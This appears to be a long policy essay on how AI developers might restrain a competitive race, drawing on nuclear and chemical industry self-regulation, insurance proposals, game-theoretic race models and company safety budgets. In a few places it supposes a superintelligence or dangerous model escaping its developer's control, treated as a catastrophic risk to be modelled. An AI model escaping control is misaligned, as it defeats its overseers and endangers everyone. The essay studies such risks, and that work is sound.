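The association eventually made its checks stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered the criticism by pointing to a modernised management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Members later had to obtain outside certification of their management systems. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme to "achieve its promise". The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence of the early failure, since the pollution comparison stops before certification became compulsory. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that a company has procedures for reducing pollution, but not that its pollution has fallen.

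### What differed between the two programmes

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of companies** | A few dozen | 130 to 160, in an industry of about 1,500 |
| **Who assessed a member** | Visiting teams | The member itself |
| **What other members learned** | Each plant's rating | What companies said in meetings |
| **Penalty for leaving or expulsion** | Loss of access to NEIL's insurance | Loss of membership |
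| **Government** | NRC could close a plant | No agency enforced the codes |

With two cases and at least five differences, no comparison can prove which one mattered most. But some explanations look stronger than others.

Peer pressure alone does not seem to be enough. The chemical association held thousands of meetings where leading companies could identify and pressure the laggards, and it considered embarrassment its best tool. But it lacked reliable information about which companies were lagging. INPO had that information at Peach Bottom and still failed until the NRC intervened, which suggests that inspection without penalties isn't enough either.

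Expulsion was a weak penalty in the chemical industry because, as Nash points out, companies can benefit from an association's lobbying without belonging to it. By contrast, a utility that left INPO would have had trouble insuring a plant worth billions. The chemical association could not easily have created a comparable penalty, because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

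King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who could be a regulator, independent certifiers, the press or campaigning groups. They note that INPO has twice given its own findings to the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King later reached a similar view of self-regulation in general, finding that effective programmes rely on pressure from government or outside organisations, and often on third parties to check compliance.

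INPO's small membership also helped it, as Olson would have predicted, though this effect is hard to separate from those of other factors. A team can visit a few dozen utilities regularly. The chemical association represented only about a tenth of the companies in King and Lenox's sample, so even if every member had complied fully, most companies could still have damaged the industry's reputation.

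### Whether INPO succeeded because its members did not compete

Most American utilities in 1979 were regulated local monopolies. A utility in Pennsylvania could not take customers from one in California, and state regulators usually allowed it to charge its customers for the cost of safety, so it lost nothing by telling other utilities how it had fixed a faulty valve. Rees lists limited competition among the reasons for INPO's success. This is a serious objection to copying INPO in an industry where companies compete for the same customers.

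INPO's later history weakens the objection somewhat. Since the late 1990s many American plants have sold their power in competitive markets, and all their owners remain members. So INPO can survive competition, though it might not have formed under it. Competition in electricity is also unusually mild, because a company can't capture the market by generating power first.

New reactor companies are a less encouraging example. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. Many of the newcomers come from Silicon Valley, and an industry consultant told Camacho that they question anything that does not contribute directly to profit. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Some of the others may join later, since most have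 never built a reactor and insurers consult INPO's standards. But the companies with the least experience are the slowest to join, although an accident at one of their plants would damage the whole industry.

### An INPO for AI

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

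Several writers now apply the idea of industry self-policing to AI. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and argues that industry bodies can use companies' expertise without burdening them excessively. Two of its recommendations are for national regulators, but most concern industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded to work together on safety.

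Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the outcome, makes the most detailed proposal. He would require frontier developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they jointly own, as utilities own NEIL. The insurer would inspect its members, set safety standards and pay for research whose results they all share. Because every developer would have to contribute, none could leave the cost of that research to the others.

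Trout expects a mutual to help with honest mistakes as well. A harmful action becomes more likely as more well-meaning people are able to take it on their own, a tendency called the "unilateralist's curse." Suppose that each of five developers has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one releases it is about 23%. If release required three of the five to agree, the chance would be about 0.1%. Developers who use similar tests and read the same research would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. Members of a mutual elect its board, and Trout considers this the closest feasible arrangement to letting competitors vote on one another's conduct.

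His proposal depends on several conditions:

- Membership must be compulsory, because the most overconfident developers are the least likely to buy insurance.
- The law must make developers clearly and strictly liable, or insurers may save money by fighting claims instead of preventing harm.
- Developers must pay premiums in advance, since the promise to share costs after an accident did little before Three Mile Island.
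- Government must protect cooperation on safety from antitrust law and remain ready to regulate more strictly.

Even if all of these held, insurance would do less about extinction than about smaller disasters. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. At the $1 million per life used earlier, 8 billion deaths would be a loss 400,000 times as large. An insurer that goes bankrupt at $20 billion loses nothing more if the damage is greater, so its premiums would not reflect the worst outcomes. It would still have a reason to prevent accidents that could lead to them, such as a dangerous model escaping its developer's control. Trout also accepts that insurers would be unlikely to fund speculative ways of building safer AI that are unrelated to the products they insure.

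Other proposals are modelled on finance and put the government in charge from the start. American stockbrokers must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry funds and a federal agency supervises. An article in Lawfare argues that the Frontier Model Forum could become a similar body, since every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it. But the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. The White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan within days, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

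These proposals address the main weakness of Responsible Care, because an outside body could inspect developers and a government could punish them, but they do less about competition. In a study of how other industries enforce security rules, RAND doubts that voluntary commitments are adequate under competitive pressure, but warns that very strict rules could burden small companies. A frontier developer that lets inspectors from rival companies into its laboratory may reveal how its next model works. A utility that admitted inspectors from other utilities in 1980 had no customers to lose to them. Independent inspectors could reduce the risk for AI developers, but they would need to understand the newest systems, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers.

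Frontier AI developers may also feel less threatened by each other's accidents than nuclear utilities did. Utilities gained nothing from the accident at Three Mile Island, but an AI company might expect to win customers from a rival that has an accident, particularly if the public can tell the companies apart. The companies' incentive to police one another would then depend on whether governments responded to an accident by restricting the whole industry.

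## Models and experiments on competing AI developers

Nuclear utilities could police one another partly because they competed little for customers, whereas AI developers compete to be first. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races to find out when competitors would hold back voluntarily. In these models, developers go too fast because each wants the reward for winning and because each leaves part of its risk to the others, which is a form of free riding. Making developers pay for the risk they impose on others would reduce the free riding but leave the reward in place.

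### How a prize for finishing first lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

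Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, so when µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Lowering its safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. The cost is an additional disaster risk of ε, but only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain equals the cost when

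s = µ / (e × n)

or teams take full precautions if this comes to more than 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Adding teams lowers safety because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
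|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information is dangerous in this model because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead.

Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because only weak teams neglect safety in that case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

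### Conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all then at OpenAI, examine how companies could escape such a race. They argue that customers, liability law and regulation push companies towards safety in most industries, but may do so less in AI, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is and many of the people it could harm are not customers. A company loses most by being cautious when being first is valuable. Askell et al. concede that being first may not be valuable, since late entrants can often copy the leader and learn more about the market before they commit.

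They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- high trust that the others will cooperate;
- large shared gains if everyone does;
- small losses for a company that cooperates alone;
- small gains for a company that exploits the others' cooperation;
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

For example, suppose that joint caution is worth 10 to each of two companies and joint racing is worth 4. Racing against a cautious rival is worth 8, and being cautious alone is worth 2. A company then does better on average by being cautious if its rival is more than 50% likely to be cautious. If being cautious alone were worth 3, the threshold would fall to about 33%. But if racing against a cautious rival were worth 11, a selfish company would race whatever it expected its rival to do, because the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

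Askell and colleagues recommend correcting misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of companies' work to oversight and rewarding those that follow safety standards. They also warn that treating companies as interested only in profit can be self-fulfilling, a danger that applies to most of the models below.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

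*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Each chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, disaster strikes at a hazard rate λ and permanently ends both firms' profits.

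A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. They can race together at speed 1, or pace themselves by advancing at speed g and staying exactly on the threshold. If the hazard is constant above the threshold and r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, then starting from the threshold,

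joint racing is worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

joint pacing is worth 1 / (r − g × (α − β))

in multiples of current annual profit. Suppose that r is 0.10 a year, α − β is 0.05, g is 0.5 and λ is 0.03. Joint racing is then worth 1/0.08, or 12.5, and joint pacing 1/0.075, or 13.3. Both firms prefer to pace, as they will whenever the hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.025 here.

Joint pacing is an equilibrium here whenever firms value it at least as much as joint racing, unlike mutual restraint in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. If one firm speeds up, its rival sees this and speeds up too, so the first firm ends up in a race that is no better for it than pacing.

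But the preference for pacing does not guarantee it, because joint racing can be an equilibrium too. A firm that is level with a determined racer cannot lower the hazard by slowing down, since the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. Even a firm in the lead may not want to slow. Giving up one unit of capability costs it α in proportional profit and avoids at most λ/(1 − g) of accumulated hazard. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.05, this second cutoff is 0.05, and the three regions look like this:

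| Hazard | Joint racing | Joint pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 13.3 | Racing only |
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 13.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | 13.3 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, the firms are in something like an assurance game, where each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The region's width is (1 − g)β. If one firm's progress did not reduce the other's profit, the region would disappear, and the firms would never be stuck in a race that both disliked.

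Faster safety research can move the firms out of this region. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.01 and 0.02, so at a hazard of 0.03 pacing would be an equilibrium and racing would not. Funding safety research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain. This effect is less reliable if danger grows gradually with the distance above the threshold, because racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

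Firms can also pause too late. If they are already above the threshold, they give up growth by pausing while existing models continue to create risk. With these numbers, two equally advanced firms would rather race than pause if safety research needed more than about 1.2 years to catch up with them.

### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

Companies develop models internally before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm can then race in secret during the delay and keep the lead it builds, even if its rival starts racing after discovering the deception.

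In the middle region, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough. At a hazard of 0.03 the limit is about 2.9 years, but at 0.026, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, it is about six months. Above a hazard of 0.05, pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay. But whenever there is a delay, racing is also an equilibrium, whatever the hazard. The firms would therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models.

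This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. They can use information to decide when to cut corners, but not to punish a rival that does. Companies that release one AI system after another are more like firms that can react, so openness about progress probably helps them more than it hurts. The older result may become more relevant near the end of a race, when a rival no longer has time to respond.

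### The prize and the hazard externality

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger comes from free riding and how much from the prize. The model follows three AI companies from the point where AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to the point where it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

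When a company speeds up, part of the risk it creates falls on its competitors, which Gan calls the hazard externality. With three companies, each takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Each also competes for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Delay is useful because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. A racing company will accept another month of delay only if this lowers the accumulated hazard by at least

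N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%. The prize is a share π of the industry's final value, here 50%, and κ measures how much each month of lead improves a company's odds, here 0.075. The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, which total about 8.3%. If one rule set the same research share for every company, nobody could gain a lead and the companies would count the whole hazard, so together they would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. The prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the difference and the hazard externality for 0.5.

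| | Computing power for capability research | Months to the end | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Companies can still do research with a share of 0.06%, because computing power in the model doubles every six months. By the end of the 69 months, 0.06% of a company's computing power is more than its entire stock at the start. If the common rule could add no more than 12 months, the companies would devote 7.7% of their computing power to research and the risk would be 47%.

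Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done before the companies are made to count all the hazard they add, but only 39% if it is done afterward. The prize and the ignored hazard reinforce each other, because a company that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it adds responds three times as strongly to the prize as one that counts all of it. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap.

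Requiring more safety work without limiting the speed of research reduces risk much less than a common rule that does both. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing companies would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would still be 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the common rule. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

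### What one company's restraint achieves

If one of Gan's three companies adopts the 0.06% share alone, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

The 18-point reduction is large, but very little of it comes from the company's example. Even if its rivals had not reacted, the risk would have fallen to about 61%, because one of the three sources of hazard had nearly disappeared.

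As a result, the company finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one-third to about 1%. Taking survival into account, its expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth. Under the common rule, each company's expected payoff would be more than three times what it gets from racing. Yet each would still gain by secretly speeding up, so in this version the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing can't sustain itself here, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because Gan's companies choose a fixed research share at the start and never respond to a cheater.

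### How much the results depend on the inputs

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Gan also chose the strength of the prize so that racing companies would spend exactly 50% on research. The prize plays a large role partly because of that choice, since something has to explain why the companies race so fast.

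If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the prize explains 44% of the gap on average, so free riding becomes the larger cause. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5–10%. If the risk is below about 11.8%, or the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of prize makes companies choose the assumed 50% research share. Companies might still race under those conditions, but the published numbers would not apply.

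If the prize depends half as much on speed, the racing risk falls to 49%. Doubling the period from 18 to 36 months changes little. The benefit of slowing down depends on how quickly safety researchers learn. If they learned nothing over time, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, so racing companies would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

The basic argument is that each company counts only part of the shared hazard and wants a lead over its rivals. This does not depend on any of these figures, so someone who doubts the inputs can accept it and still reject the claim that a common rule would reduce the risk from 75% to 6%.

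### More companies, and companies that publish everything

With two companies instead of three, Gan finds that each spends 11% on research and the risk is 53%. With four or five, each spends the maximum of 95% and the risk is 81%. When a company is added, each company takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has another rival to beat. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own hazard, companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five.

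Most of these results favour having few developers, who could also monitor one another more easily. But mergers would concentrate power, a drawback that the models leave out.

In Gan's model, companies would slow down to the pace of the common rule without any agreement if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance all the others, and each would take account of the whole hazard this added.

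Gan presents this as an ideal case. A company that publishes late gets its head start back, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. The model ignores the fact that published findings reach foreign competitors. In reality, the findings could also help groups that the current leaders consider far too reckless.

### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them to play competing companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end received 100 points, which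 were split if the players tied.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. A player who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, and the risk was proportionally lower for those who had chosen it in fewer rounds.

The data supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured with a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The rules may explain the first result. In an average race of nine rounds, one Unsafe choice against an opponent who always played Safe was enough to win all 100 points and carried a setback risk of only 10%, even in the 90% version.

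Fernández Domingos and Han also found, across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. This resembles conditional cooperation in public goods games.

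The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players who had just played Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the pattern was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the pattern seemed, if anything, to be reversed. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. The researchers also caution that the patterns do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

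The experiment tests the pressure of a race but not free riding on a shared risk. A player's Unsafe choices could make the opponent lose the prize but could never cause the opponent a setback. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), has language models play the same game and adds versions with more than two companies, but it too limits setbacks to the winner or tied winners. In a version with shared risk, one player's setback would wipe out everyone's earnings. People might then choose Unsafe less often, to protect themselves and others, or more often, because their own caution would no longer keep them safe.

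### States that choose a moratorium out of self-interest

Opponents of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, often argue that no country could safely stop while a rival continued. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for two rival states. A state that races moves faster but runs a 15% risk that its superintelligence will escape control, which would be catastrophic for both. A state that observes a moratorium takes no such risk but is more likely to lose the race.

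The result depends mainly on C, the cost of catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, a safe victory is worth 1, defeat by a safe rival 0 and catastrophe −C. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas give three ranges:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Either both race or both stop |
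| Above 8.9 | Both stop |

These ranges closely resemble Fudenberg and Koh's three regions. A state would be willing to stop if it trusted its rival to stop too and considered the drop from defeat to extinction at least twice as large as the drop from victory to defeat. Both thresholds would be lower if the loser shared some of the benefits.

When the states are unequal, one can stop while the other keeps racing. If C is 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both stopped, the leader does best to stop even if the weaker state races. The weaker state then keeps racing, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader's restraint therefore reduces the danger but does not eliminate it.

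The model makes a moratorium look easier than it would be. In the model, when both states stop, one of them still eventually obtains superintelligence, with no risk and no loss from the delay. An actual moratorium might last for decades without anyone finding a safe method, and a state that expected this would be less willing to join. The 15% risk is also an assumption, and with a 5% risk, even equally matched states would both race unless C was above 2.9.

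Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly regard loss of control as harmful, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government cares more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

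### What the models assume about shared risk

Whether one developer's restraint makes anyone safer depends on how each model connects conduct to danger.

| | Whose conduct creates the risk | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winning team's | All teams |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The most capable firm's | Both firms |
| Gan | Every company's, added together | All companies |
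| Fernández Domingos and Han | Each player's own | That player, if first or tied |
| Roussel and colleagues | The winning state's | Both states |

One company's restraint achieves the most in Gan's model because every company adds its own hazard. If the danger comes only from the most advanced system, a company that pauses while tied with a rival that keeps racing gives up profit without making anyone safer. For a company considering whether to stop alone, the exact size of the prize matters less than the earlier distinction between systems that each add a small risk and a single system that would be fatal whoever built it.

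The models also understate free riding, because they include only the competitors' own losses. Gan's common rule, for instance, maximises the companies' payoffs and leaves a risk of about 6%, while the benevolent planner in Growiec and Prettner's baseline would accept at most a 0.28% chance of extinction. The companies could therefore stop free riding on one another and still impose far too much risk on everyone else.

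Most of the models treat the speed of safety research as fixed. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, and Gan's companies cannot choose how much to spend on safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two competitors that learn about safety by waiting, also treats the speed as fixed, but suggests an extension in which the competitors choose how much to invest. These models therefore describe restraint but not the decision to pay for research that would also protect a rival.

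## What AI companies spend on safety and share with rivals

AI companies can sell reliability and privacy to their customers, but other safety work protects everyone, customers or not. This work includes published methods for keeping models under control, warnings about dangerous abilities, and tests that any developer can use. Competition gives companies a strong reason to pay for better products but little reason to pay for protection that rivals and the public get free.

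### Safety that customers pay for

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models safety that businesses will pay for. One company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider can train the model to make fewer errors for every agency, and each agency can then train its own version further. The provider doesn't bear these losses directly, but agencies will pay it more for a safer model.

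An agency's cost of serving a customer is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the agency collects, and n is the amount the provider collects. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a. The parameter b measures how expensive errors are, and β measures how quickly extra data reduces them. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data is less suited to an agency's work than the agency's own data.

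Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot also wins customers from other agencies. Under Tsoy's formulas, each agency aims for about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximise that profit if there are five agencies, β is 1 and their services are halfway between unrelated and identical.

The provider may spend too little, because the agencies take part of the gain from its work. If it keeps half the gain in each negotiation and charges a flat fee, and ρ is 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, at least while the agencies still do some of their own training. The agencies would gain collectively by paying it to do more, but each negotiates only its own fee.

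The final chatbots in this example are no less safe, because each agency makes up the provider's shortfall with its own data. The industry therefore pays several times for work that the provider could have done once. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Competition would not correct a shortfall in safety work on those risks in the same way, because an agency that did more would protect its rivals' customers as much as its own.

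*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar distinction for frontier developers. Hallucinations, invented facts that a model presents as true, discourage banks and other cautious customers from relying on AI, so a developer that eliminated them would gain a large advantage. Insurers have also begun to cover small and medium-sized failures of AI products, which suggests this market works fairly well. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no comparable increase in sales, and a start-up under pressure to raise revenue quickly may feel it can't afford to prepare for one.

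As evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing a model. He also cites Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, in which the share who wanted more priority for safety research stayed the same however that research was described, but fewer said "much more" when the examples included biased decisions by AI. The survey result is only indirect evidence, because the question was about society's priorities rather than companies' budgets.

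Anthropic reportedly moved some of its product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August 2026. Customers value all three, so the company could expect to recover part of the cost. Better security also protects everyone else if it prevents the theft of a dangerous model. The same spending can therefore protect both customers and the public, and companies can most easily justify protecting the public when their customers want the same thing.

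### Research that rivals can use for free

A spillover is the part of the benefit from a firm's research that goes to others who did not pay for the research. Spillovers are especially common for ideas and algorithms, which rivals can easily copy. Research also has a fixed cost, which is the same whether one company uses the result or all of them do.

Suppose a new method for controlling AI costs $100 million to develop and would be worth $40 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $200 million, but no developer would spend $100 million to gain $40 million. If the method were worth $120 million to each, any of them would pay for it alone, but each would rather wait for another to pay. If they could keep their results secret, all five might develop it separately, spending $500 million on work that needed to be done only once.

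These problems affect some safety research more than others. Companies have heavily refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, because it improves their current products. Trout argues that more capable systems may need entirely new methods, such as designs with mathematical guarantees. This work is more exploratory, so it costs more before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and rivals can use whatever it discovers. Trout observes that the relevant fields are very young, dating research on controlling useful but untrustworthy AI to 2024 and serious study of neural networks' internal circuits to 2020.

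Company publications fit this explanation. Oscar Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers in three areas where they also expected companies' incentives to stay weak: systems that are safe by design, safety when many AI systems interact, and the deliberate creation of misaligned models for study. The companies may have done work they did not publish.

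### What is known about company budgets

Public figures on company safety budgets are scarce. In March 2025, Fox (2025) estimated in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that companies, governments, universities and charities together spent less than $400 million a year on alignment research. He took an estimate of $176 million for philanthropy, industry and academia, added $100 million for government AI safety institutes, and left a generous margin for error. His ceiling is probably too low now. The 13 philanthropic funders listed earlier gave $566 million to AI safety in 2025, although part of this paid for policy work and other activities outside Fox's definition.

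Anthropic's finances suggest what a frontier developer could afford. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That is 22 times Fox's ceiling of $400 million a year for the whole world. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand, and $400 million would be about 0.3% of that.

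None of these totals shows how much went to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share would include training more capable models as well as safety research. Gan's own model gives safety 5% of a company's computing power, but that figure is an assumption.

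Figures on safety staff are also patchy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had reduced the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's count, and it leaves out the many other people OpenAI employed to prevent misuse of its products. A count that included them would be much larger.

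Any published safety budget would need a similarly clear definition. Suppose one company spends $900 million on filters and reliability and $100 million on alignment research that it publishes, while another spends $300 million, all of it on published alignment research. The second company contributes three times as much to the shared good despite its smaller safety budget. A useful disclosure would separate spending on product safety, security and research on catastrophic risk, and show how much of the research the company published.

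### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years. People often shortened this to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which would have been a far larger commitment.

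If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of its 2023 capacity will be 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and just over 1% after four. If the pledge instead meant using up a fifth of a fixed stock over four years, the team would receive an average of 5% of that stock each year.

The team did produce some public goods. In December 2023 it published experiments on whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, with support from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. But in May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to receiving the computing power it was promised. They said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

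Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune's sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but Leike's statement supports their main point. It is less certain how far OpenAI fell short, because nobody outside the company can check how much computing power the team received.

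OpenAI gained much of the reputational benefit when it made the pledge, but it only had to give up the computing power later. Demand for its products was also growing, so it could have profitably used every chip it gave to the team elsewhere. A company in this position will be tempted to break its promise if there is no penalty for doing so, even if it made the promise sincerely. A stronger pledge would have set a percentage of current computing power, required regular reports and let someone outside the company check them.

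Leike joined Anthropic later that month and continued working on alignment there. The field lost less than OpenAI did, because researchers can take their skills to a company more willing to pay for them.

### What companies share with one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. That October, they and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers. In early 2026, Anthropic alone was spending $10 million on computing power and infrastructure about every five hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the companies were much smaller in 2023 and $10 million can support many academics. But it suggests that the members treated the fund as a minor expense, even though a larger one would have benefited all of them.

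Sharing information can cost much less than funding research. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. A company that warns its rivals about a new attack method gives up little, because criminals threaten all of them. But a company that reveals a flaw found only in its own model could lose customers.

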